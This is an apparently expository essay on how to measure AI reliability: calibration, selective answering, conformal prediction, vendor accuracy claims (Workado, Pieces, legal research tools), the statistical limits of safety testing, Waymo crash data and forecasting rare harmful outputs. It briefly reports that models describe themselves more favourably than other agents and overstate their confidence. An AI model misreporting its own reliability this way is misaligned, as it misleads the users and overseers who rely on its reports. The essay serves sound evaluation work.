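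The correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so the models' answers showed no sign of containing special information about themselves. On the capability test, where models largely do poorly on the same subjects, a model's measured results had a correlation of 0.06 with its self-description and 0.83 with the average results of other models. A buyer who can't test a model would therefore learn more from published results for similar models than from asking it.

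The models also described themselves more favorably than they described AI agents in general, predicting rates 15 points lower for themselves on tests where a high rate is harmful. Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the confidence interval does not rule out a modest improvement.

### Answering only when confident

Even poorly calibrated confidence can be useful if it separates right answers from wrong ones. In *selective answering*, a system gives only the answers above a confidence threshold and withholds the rest or passes them to someone else. For the 100 answers in the invented table, the choice of threshold has these effects:

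| Answers accepted | Share answered | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 20% |
| Confidence of 80% or more | 80% | 14% |
| Confidence of 95% | 50% | 10% |

Plotting the error rate against the share of questions answered shows how many fewer questions the model answers for each reduction in errors. If a user can tolerate only 5% errors, no confidence threshold will make this model good enough. For a model that always states 80% confidence, the plot has only one point, at a 20% error rate.

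Models don't reliably apply such a threshold themselves. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. The models answered almost every question, even when a wrong answer lost them up to 100 points and a right answer earned one. The researchers then applied the best threshold themselves, *k*/(1 + *k*) for a penalty of *k*, to each model's stated confidence.

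Withholding answers whose confidence fell below a threshold reduced the losses of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Wang and colleagues take this reduction as evidence that the confidence was useful. But with penalties of ten points or more, every model still averaged below zero, the score of a program that never answered. Gemini 3 Flash had an average confidence of 89% and a calibration error of 50 points, which means many of its wrong answers would pass a threshold of 91%.

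Better confidence signals allow better thresholds for accepting answers. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with agreement between answers in three mid-sized reasoning models. On mathematics, stated confidence from a single answer had a discrimination of 71%. Asking eight times raised this to 81%, and agreement among the eight answers reached 79%. Averaging the two signals gave 84% with only two answers. The gain was smaller on law questions, from 57% to 65%, so a lawyer would still have trouble identifying the wrong answers.

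A low-confidence question can also go to a larger model. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, tried this with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They first corrected the confidence by fitting a curve to checked answers:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*az* + *b*))

Here *z* is the average raw score the model gave the words in its answer, and *a* and *b* are the fitted numbers. On MMLU questions that the researchers hadn't used for fitting, the small model's calibration error fell from 18 to 9 points. When *a* is positive, the correction doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination.

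Next, the researchers grouped questions by the small model's confidence and calculated how much more confident the large model was in each group. They sent new questions to the large model if this difference was big for their group. Averaged over different ways of dividing the work, this recovered about 70% of the accuracy gap between the two models on MMLU and 75% on school mathematics. Choosing questions at random would recover 50%. In a similar experiment with image models, the figure was 80% on ordinary pictures but only 54%, hardly better than chance, on pictures with heavy artificial fog.

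### What conformal methods guarantee

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's confidence to produce a set of answers, rather than a single one, that is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. The guarantee doesn't assume that the model is calibrated.

Suppose a hospital has 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers. For each question, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, which might be 0.7. For a new question, it lists every option with a score of 0.7 or less, meaning a probability of at least 30%. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the right answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places, in which case the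 list includes the right answer.

This works for a bad model too, but the sets will be long, and a set that lists every option is useless even though it always contains the right answer. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only 99 calibration questions, the hospital's actual rate could easily be 87% or 93%.

The guarantee applies to new cases as a group and provides little information about any one of them. If 80% of the hospital's questions are routine and their sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, the rate for the other questions can be as low as 70%, since 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. A doctor with an unusual case can't assume that the 90% rate applies to it.

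Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee also depends on conditions staying the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four models for 90% coverage, but coverage fell to 74% when the models saw the same questions alongside wrong answers from other AI systems. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) address changes in the mix of questions by giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. This reweighting can't help if the correct answers have changed, for example because of a new treatment guideline.

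Users who want a single answer need a different guarantee. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that limits the chance that a system both answers and is wrong. A system that answers only 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong would meet a 5% limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead aims to limit the error rate among the answers the system gives, which is the figure users need if they see only those answers.

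### Using confidence after checking it

The tax firm that checked 400 random answers and found 32 errors could also have recorded the assistant's stated confidence in each answer. Suppose 300 answers had a confidence of at least 90% and 9 of them were wrong, while 23 of the other 100 were wrong. The error rates would be 3% and 23%. If the firm reviewed every answer below 90%, it would check a quarter of the output and could catch up to 72% of the errors. It should confirm these rates on a fresh sample, because a threshold chosen to fit one set of answers tends to work better on that set than on others.

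The firm could also use the two rates to estimate how a change in its work would affect its overall error rate before anyone checks the new answers. If the share of answers below 90% rose from 25% to 40%, the expected error rate would rise from 8% to about 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 23% = 11%.

That forecast is reliable only while the two measured rates remain accurate. If an update made the assistant state at least 90% confidence in every answer, the same calculation would predict an error rate of 3%, even if the answers were no better than before. Staff would also stop reviewing the answers that used to fall below the threshold. The firm therefore has to keep checking a random sample of the high-confidence answers, because staff don't otherwise review them.

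## What are developers' and sellers' accuracy figures worth?

A tax firm can check an AI assistant's answers once it has the assistant. When choosing which one to buy, it mostly has to rely on accuracy figures from the companies that make or sell these tools, and those figures can mislead the firm even when they are true.

Suppose a seller tests its assistant on five sets of 200 tax questions, and it gets 96%, 91%, 88%, 84% and 79% of them right, or 876 of the 1,000 overall (about 88%). Of the rest, it declines to answer 50 and gets 74 wrong, and 10 of the wrong answers would cost a client a lot of money. The seller can truthfully advertise 88% accuracy. It can also truthfully advertise 92% by leaving out the declined questions, 96% by mentioning only the best set, or a "serious error rate" of 1% by counting only the costly mistakes. If the seller ran the tests with web search on but sells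 the product without it, even the 88% figure describes a system that customers can't buy.

### A detector tested on the wrong kind of text

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. In its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), traced that figure to students in Norway who had built the tool's underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. The students trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published its test results on academic and other text.

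The 98.3% came from the academic text. On other text, the students' best result was 74.5%. Workado hadn't built or adjusted the model, and it ran no tests of its own on the marketing copy and similar writing that its customers typically submitted. It also advertised the detector for text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the students had trained it only on text from ChatGPT.

The number most often repeated from this case is 53%, which the FTC's first press notice calls the detector's accuracy rate on general content. In the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written, non-academic text that the model caught, so it is a sensitivity. If half of the test texts were AI-written and both figures came from the same test, the model also correctly passed about 96% of the human-written texts. Its accuracy would then depend heavily on who was using it:

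| Share of texts that are AI-written | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 74.5% |
| 100% | 53% |

The last row describes customers who wanted to know whether their own AI-written copy would pass as human, and for them the FTC's comparison with a coin toss is fair. A teacher whose students are mostly honest is in the first row. If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, the detector catches 53 of them and wrongly flags about 38 of the other 900, so roughly two in five accusations would be false.

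Workado settled, so no court tested the allegations. The FTC's final order bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) lists another requirement that would have helped buyers more directly. Workado must post a description of the evidence on its website within a day of making such a claim. A customer who had read that the evidence was a test on research abstracts could have seen that the accuracy figure might not hold for other kinds of writing.

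### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for the hospital staff treating them. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, according to Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. The Texas Attorney General accused the company of making false and misleading statements about accuracy (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024).

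Someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucination to support that rate with 95% confidence, by the 3/*n* rule for a test without failures (3 / 0.00001 = 300,000). If they found one, they would need to check about 474,000 in total. At ten minutes per summary, 300,000 checks take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of one clinician's working time. A company could fail this test even if its claim were true. If the real rate were half the advertised one, the chance of finding no severe hallucination in 300,000 summaries would be only about 22%.

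Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* puts the number of summaries Pieces had produced at more than 5.4 million, so the company had plenty to check. But a summary that drew no complaint had not necessarily been checked. If only one severe hallucination in ten led to a report, the company would need about 3 million summaries without a report to support its claimed rate.

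An AI judge could screen the summaries much more cheaply, with clinicians reading only the ones it flagged. But to measure the judge's sensitivity, the company would need many real severe hallucinations, and if its claim is true, it would have to search millions of summaries to find them.

The claim also needs a unit and a definition of hallucination. One severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries would mean up to 54 in 5.4 million summaries. If the unit were a single statement and each summary contained 50, the same rate would mean up to 2,700, or one for every 2,000 summaries. If "hallucination" covers only invented statements, a summary that omits a patient's penicillin allergy may contain none, though the omission could kill the patient.

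The settlement requires Pieces, when it advertises such a metric, either to disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it or to hire an independent auditor, according to Fox. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement ended a dispute about advertising and didn't establish the true rate.

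### Legal research without hallucinations?

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters own the two legal databases that American lawyers know best. In 2023 and early 2024, both added AI tools that find documents in a database and use a language model to write an answer from them. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on its trusted content.

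In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested these promises. They wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before running them, so that nobody could suspect them of picking questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned differences between courts or changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers pasted each question into the tools by hand and graded every answer themselves. Another grader independently regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them.

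An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its key points. The last column is calculated from the others:

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
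| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same headline rate, but a lawyer who got a full answer from Ask Practical Law AI was about twice as likely to be misled as one who got a full answer from Lexis+ AI. The Westlaw tool, which belongs to Thomson Reuters, as does Ask Practical Law AI, gave the longest answers. They averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for mistakes.

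LexisNexis's promise may have been true in a narrow sense. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided. Magesh and colleagues point out that if a working link to a genuine document is enough, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also be free of hallucinations.

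Some of the vendors' objections were good ones. The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on practice guides instead of cases and statutes. Thomson Reuters complained that the tool was not built for research in primary law and was meant to decline such questions, which explains most of its 62% rate of incomplete answers. But the researchers had asked three times for access to the company's Westlaw tool, and the company had refused. After the company gave them access, they found that the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

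Thomson Reuters then replied that its own tests showed accuracy of about 90% "based on how our customers use it", and that the study included kinds of questions it rarely or never sees. Its tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. LexisNexis gave no number. Its product chief says only, in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), that the company's own analysis suggests "a much lower rate" of error and that a newer version had addressed many of the problems.

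A different mix of questions probably wouldn't by itself turn a hallucination rate of 33% into an error rate of 10%. Magesh and colleagues found that hallucinations stayed common on general research questions, the most ordinary kind, so giving those more weight wouldn't remove the gap. Thomson Reuters' questions may have been easier within each type, or its lawyers may have accepted weak citations that the Stanford graders counted as hallucinations. Nobody outside the company can check either explanation without its questions, counts and grading rules.

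Magesh and colleagues wanted to know whether the tools had solved the problem of hallucination, as the advertising suggested. Hard questions are a fair test of that claim, and the study's answer is convincing. The researchers don't present their rates as estimates for everyday use, and the study is a much weaker guide to how often a particular firm's lawyers would have got a wrong answer in 2024. It is weaker still as a guide to the tools now on sale.

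Scores from newer tests can't be read as a direct continuation of the earlier ones. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 questions from law firms to three smaller legal products and ChatGPT in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing where they came from. The products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports 71% for lawyers working without AI. These scores are average grades that include partial credit, so 80% doesn't mean that 20% of the answers were false. The questions also specified which body of law to search, which made them easier than the questions lawyers usually start with.

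*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a finding that the rate of hallucinated citations didn't consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of the field, says that such studies measure different tasks and appear slowly while the products change fast.

### Choosing which results to publish

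The 2025 Vals results for legal research don't include Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis. Vals AI tests a product only with the seller's consent and lets the seller withdraw before publication. According to LawSites, those two companies didn't opt in, and a third large vendor, vLex, took part but then withdrew, saying the test wasn't designed for enterprise tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that LexisNexis had also withdrawn from the published parts of an earlier round after Vals evaluated its product.

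Sellers can have innocent reasons to withdraw. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) mentions the complaint that scores are out of date by the time they appear, and suggests that big brands have more to lose from falling a point behind. But if sellers are more likely to withdraw after a bad result, the published scores will overstate the market's overall performance, even though each score is correct. Vals could reduce this bias by making sellers commit to publication before they see their scores.

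A developer can inflate its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could do this privately on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Arena votes measure which answers people prefer, not which are accurate, but choosing the best score has the same effect on any test.

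Testing many versions of a model and announcing the best score tends to overstate accuracy. Suppose 27 versions would each get 80% of questions right in the long run, and the developer tests each on 200 questions. The standard error of each score is about 2.8 points. If the results vary independently, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high, so the developer could announce nearly 86% for a model that is no better than the other 26. Picking the highest scorer is sensible when the versions really differ, but the developer would need to test it again on new questions to correct the announced score.

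Test settings can affect a score as much as the model version does. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch AI, which created the test, ran the version that OpenAI released the following April, it scored about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger internal setup, more computing time or a different selection of problems. Both figures may well be right, but only the lower one was measured on a system customers could use.

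In a more recent example from Thomson Reuters, *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that lawyers reviewed the company's CoCounsel Legal on 50 long tasks and judged its work better than the expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of them. With 50 tasks, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The bigger problem is that on the rest, the product may have been as good as the expert, slightly worse or badly wrong. Alexander gives no error rate, although he rightly argues that a real case cited for something it doesn't support can be more dangerous than an invented one.

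### What the law asks for

US consumer law sets no minimum accuracy for a text detector. It requires a seller's claim to be truthful and backed by evidence. Authorities usually act after customers have seen the claim. Workado's advertisements had stopped more than a year before the FTC's order became final.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy for their purpose, and providers must declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and helping judges research the law, but a research tool for law firms would normally not count as high-risk. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe the system's intended purpose and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy. A provider would have trouble meeting these requirements if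 it declared 98.3% accuracy on research abstracts for a tool meant for marketing copy.

The Act doesn't say which metric to use or how many cases to test, and for most of the listed uses the provider assesses its own system. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the details. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply once the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. None was ready in November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules and gave the standards' delay as a reason. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that the duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

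### A figure that buyers could use

Developers' figures deserve some attention because developers could produce better ones than anyone else. Thomson Reuters knows what its customers ask, while Magesh and colleagues had to guess, and Google has the same advantage over critics of its AI Overviews. LexisNexis says its legal experts have rated hundreds of thousands of sample answers, whereas Magesh and colleagues tested 202 questions, partly because the vendors restricted access to their tools. A developer can also test every new version before release and inspect the system to find out whether an error came from the search or the model.

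What outsiders lack is a reason to believe that they are seeing all of the results. Four things would help:

- *A protocol fixed in advance.* The company publishes its choice of questions, its definition of an error and its grading rules before the test, and then reports the result whatever it is.
- *Counts.* It gives the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers, so that readers can calculate the rate they need and its margin of error.
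- *A named version.* It states which product it tested, with which settings, tools and documents, and on what date.
- *An outside rerun.* Someone without a stake in the result repeats at least part of the test, if necessary on questions that the company has never seen, as in a sequestered test.

A hypothetical seller of a tax assistant could meet all four requirements in a few lines. The seller registers a plan to test version 3.2, at its default settings, on 1,000 questions drawn at random from the previous month's customer log. The assistant answers 880 correctly and 70 incorrectly, and declines to answer 50. An accounting firm, which must keep the questions confidential because they come from real clients, then tests the assistant on 200 new questions from the same log and finds 12 wrong answers.

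The seller's error rate is 7% of all questions, give or take 1.6 points, and the accounting firm's is 6%, give or take 3.3, so the two figures are consistent. The rerun was too small to show whether the true rate was 6% or 8%, but it would expose a gross exaggeration. If the seller had advertised 2%, the accounting firm should have found about four wrong answers, and chance would produce 12 or more only about once in 1,000 such reruns.

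## How much testing would show that a system is safe enough?

Checking 200 answers can expose a seller who advertises a 2% error rate for a product that gets 6% wrong. Safety targets are usually much stricter, and the number of trials needed grows in proportion. It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is under 1 in 1,000, and about 300,000 to show that it is under 1 in 100,000 (the 3/*n* rule). Aviation regulators use a target of about one per billion flight hours for the most dangerous failures of airliner systems. To show that a system meets this target, a single test unit would have to run without a failure for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, and a thousand units running at once would still need about 340 years.

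One failure during the test raises all these numbers by more than half:

| Failures seen | Trials to show under 1 in 1,000 | Trials to show under 1 in 100,000 | Time to show under one per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 300,000 | 340,000 years |
| 1 | 4,700 | 470,000 | 540,000 years |
| 2 | 6,300 | 630,000 | 720,000 years |
| 5 | 10,500 | 1,050,000 | 1.2 million years |

Testers have to decide how many trials to run, and how many failures to allow, before they start. If they plan 3,000 trials, see one failure and then run another 1,700, they give a bad system two chances to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the first test, and a further 2.7% chance of failing once in the first 3,000 trials and not at all in the next 1,700. If the developer repairs the fault instead, the earlier trials tested a different system, so strictly speaking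 the count starts again at zero.

Good systems can also fail the test. Even if a system's true failure rate is a tenth of the 1-in-1,000 target, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials.

A developer can get 300,000 answers from a language model fairly quickly, so the harder part is noticing the failures.

### Why testing runs out

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody can establish the reliability of life-critical software by experiment. They first argued that testing would take too long, and then examined two ways around this problem. One was to record how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, and extrapolate. But a program close to the target reliability fails so seldom that collecting enough failures to fit the curve would also take far too long.

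The other way was redundancy. If two components each fail once in 30,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours, and engineers can test each component separately. This often works for hardware that wears out. But two copies of a program have the same bugs, and programmers who write separate versions may make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Confirming that the versions fail independently would require testing the pair for about as long as a single system with the same target failure rate.

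Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking how much confidence a test without failures should give an observer. An observer who starts with no other information and sees *t* hours without a failure should give the system a *t*/(*t* + *u*) chance of running another *u* hours without failing. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 is only one half, and the chance of another billion is about 1 in 100,000. Claiming more requires strong confidence from other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good programming practice or anything else available could justify enough confidence.

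These arguments apply to extreme targets. A company that needs fewer than one failure in 1,000 can test for that directly. The arguments also concern what anyone can show, so a system may well meet a target that no test could confirm.

### Evidence from outside the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* points out that nobody would develop a driverless car without taking many precautions, and that these support some confidence before the car reaches the road. The sensible question is then how much testing adds to that confidence.

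A *conservative Bayesian* calculation answers it without requiring the assessor to state a complete set of beliefs. The assessor only has to be able to defend one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000." The calculation fills in everything else in the least favourable way. If the system is good, its failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, and if it is bad, its rate is just above the target, where a test has the most trouble exposing it. Write *θ* for the prior confidence, *ε* for the rate it refers to and *p* for the target. After *n* clean trials,

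confidence that the target is met = *θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

With a target of 1 in 1,000 and *ε* at 1 in 10,000, these are the clean trials needed for 95% confidence:

| Prior confidence | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 75% | 2,050 |
| 90% | 830 |

Good prior evidence can cut the testing needed by nearly three quarters, but too much remains to verify a target of one failure in a billion hours. An assessor who is already 90% confident that a system fails at most once in 10 billion hours would need 830 million hours without failure, or about 95,000 years, to be 95% confident that it meets the target. A test of 10,000 hours would raise that confidence from 90% to 90.00008%. The contributor to the mailing list also reports that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

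A single failure can also invalidate this calculation. In the least favourable case, all of the assessor's 90% confidence was in a system that never fails, which the failure rules out. To continue, the assessor must also justify a lower limit for the failure rate. Even the 90% confidence is hard to justify for a language model, because nobody can work out how it will behave from its billions of parameters, the way an engineer can work out how a short control program will behave.

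Independent safeguards can reduce the testing much more. Suppose an AI tool writes a wrong drug dose at most once in 1,000 drafts, and a separate program that checks doses against a table misses at most 1% of the wrong ones. Together they let through at most one in 100,000. The hospital could support the first figure with 3,000 clean drafts and the second with 300 planted errors, all caught, instead of running 300,000 drafts. (Each figure has its own 5% risk of being too low, so confidence in the combination is only about 90%.)

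Butler and Finelli's objection also applies here. If one wrong dose in ten comes from an outdated guideline that the table also contains, the program will miss about 11% of wrong doses, and one in 9,200 drafts will go through with an error. Planted errors wouldn't reveal this unless some of them came from the same guideline. A second language model is a particularly doubtful safeguard. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their failure rates gave a misleading answer.

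The third reply is to make each failure less harmful, so that a higher failure rate is acceptable. A company that lets an AI agent pay 100,000 invoices a year can expect up to 100 wrong payments if 3,000 trials without an error have put the error rate below 1 in 1,000. With a limit of €1,000 per payment, it can lose at most about €100,000. Without a limit, one wrong payment could cost millions, and the company would need a failure rate too low to demonstrate feasibly. Nothing similar can limit the harm from a car at speed, but for everyday uses of AI this is probably the most practical of the three replies, since a payment limit is a few lines of ordinary code that someone can test.

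### Driverless cars

Human drivers set a demanding standard because they cause very few deaths per mile. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they meet it. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure rule, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. One death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

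Injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same test needs only 3.9 million miles. The precision of a measured rate depends on the number of events observed. To estimate a rate to within 20%, a researcher needs (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events. At human drivers' rates, it takes about 125 million miles to observe 96 injuries and 8.8 billion to observe 96 deaths.

Showing that cars are *better* than people can take longer still. Write *λ*₀ for the human rate and *λ*₁ for the cars' true rate. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference with 95% confidence, the cars must drive about

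miles = *λ*₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (*λ*₀ − *λ*₁)]²

If self-driving cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, showing this would take 11 billion miles of test driving. If they cause 5% fewer, it would take 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove the cars' safety through test driving before selling them. At the time, Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles in six years.

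Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. These miles come from its taxi service, so Waymo gathered much of the evidence only after it had started carrying the public. The total is almost exactly what Kalra and Paddock asked for, but it is better evidence on some questions than on others.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
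|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The injury rate corresponds to about 182 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. With 182 crashes, the margin of error is about 15% of the rate, so chance can't explain the gap. The last row is based on only about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected for human drivers. That count could easily have been one or eight by chance, but even eight would be an 86% reduction.

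Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries and gives no separate death rate. At the national human rate, there would be about three deaths in the 271 million miles driven so far, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would still have a 21% chance of causing no more than one. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers would take 275 million miles with no deaths, or 578 million with no more than two. If the cars really cause 80% fewer deaths, they have a 55% chance of achieving the first result and an 87% chance of achieving the second. For an improvement that large, the question of deaths could be settled at about twice the present distance, while a small improvement would take billions of miles to show.

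Until then, any reduction in deaths has to be inferred from the reduction in injuries. The drop in serious injuries makes that inference plausible, but the improvement differs by type of crash. There were 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. A rare fault that causes few minor crashes and an occasional terrible one would hardly show in the injury rate.

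#### Compared with which drivers?

The 82% reduction also depends on the human benchmark of 3.77. Kalra and Paddock's national figure of 0.77 injuries per million miles, which would shrink the reduction to 13%, isn't a fair comparison because it counts injured people instead of vehicles in injury crashes and includes freeways. Waymo's benchmark uses police records from its own cities, excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

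Deciding which crashes to count matters even more for minor collisions, because driverless-car companies must report contacts that a human driver would never mention to the police. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reviewed 736 crashes of automated cars and estimates in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that only 22% would have met the usual standard for a police report. Comparing all 736 with police-reported human crashes would make the cars look several times worse.

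The human drivers in Waymo's benchmark include drunk and exhausted ones. This is the right comparison for a city that wants to know what would happen if driverless taxis replaced average traffic, but it's too lenient for a sober, careful driver deciding whether to take one. Waymo says it can't easily calculate a crash rate for unimpaired drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. The benchmark also changes over time. US deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars got safer.

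#### Compared with which software?

Waymo's miles also come from many versions of its software. Suppose a fleet drives 15 million miles a month and gets a major monthly update. If a version causes no injuries, it has enough miles to show a human-level injury rate, based on Kalra and Paddock's national figure. But 15 million miles without a death only show that the death rate is below 20 per 100 million miles, which is 18 times the human rate. Anyone who adds up the miles of all versions assumes that no update made the cars much more dangerous.

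That assumption may be reasonable for a small update that has passed the company's other tests. Even when it is unrealistic, an assessor can use it to check whether a claim would hold if nothing had ever changed and all the evidence counted, as a message in the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* explains. If the claim fails even then, as a claim about deaths based on 15 million miles would, there is no need to argue about the updates.

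### Rare failures of language models

Traffic researchers learn about rare deaths from more frequent injuries. Researchers can do something similar with language models, because a prompt that got a harmless answer may have had a small chance of getting a harmful one. If 1,000 test prompts each get one answer and all are harmless, the zero-failure rule gives a failure rate below 0.3%. A service handling 100,000 such prompts a day could still have up to 300 failures daily.

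In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the chance that each prompt produces a harmful answer, which they call the prompt's *elicitation probability*. They can estimate it by asking for many answers to the same prompt. For a particular harmful sentence, they can also calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each word. They then extrapolate from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test to the more dangerous ones that a larger number of users would enter.

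If *p* is the elicitation probability of the worst prompt among *n*, the method assumes that −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor every time *n* grows tenfold. In this invented example, the first two rows come from a test and the others are forecasts:

| Number of prompts | −ln *p* | Chance that the worst prompt gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
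| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

Each step multiplies −ln *p* by two thirds. The real method defines each score as −ln(−ln *p*), plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is, and fits a line through them. Its justification comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

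From the forecast, the researchers can also calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when each prompt is very unlikely to produce one. If a million prompts each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

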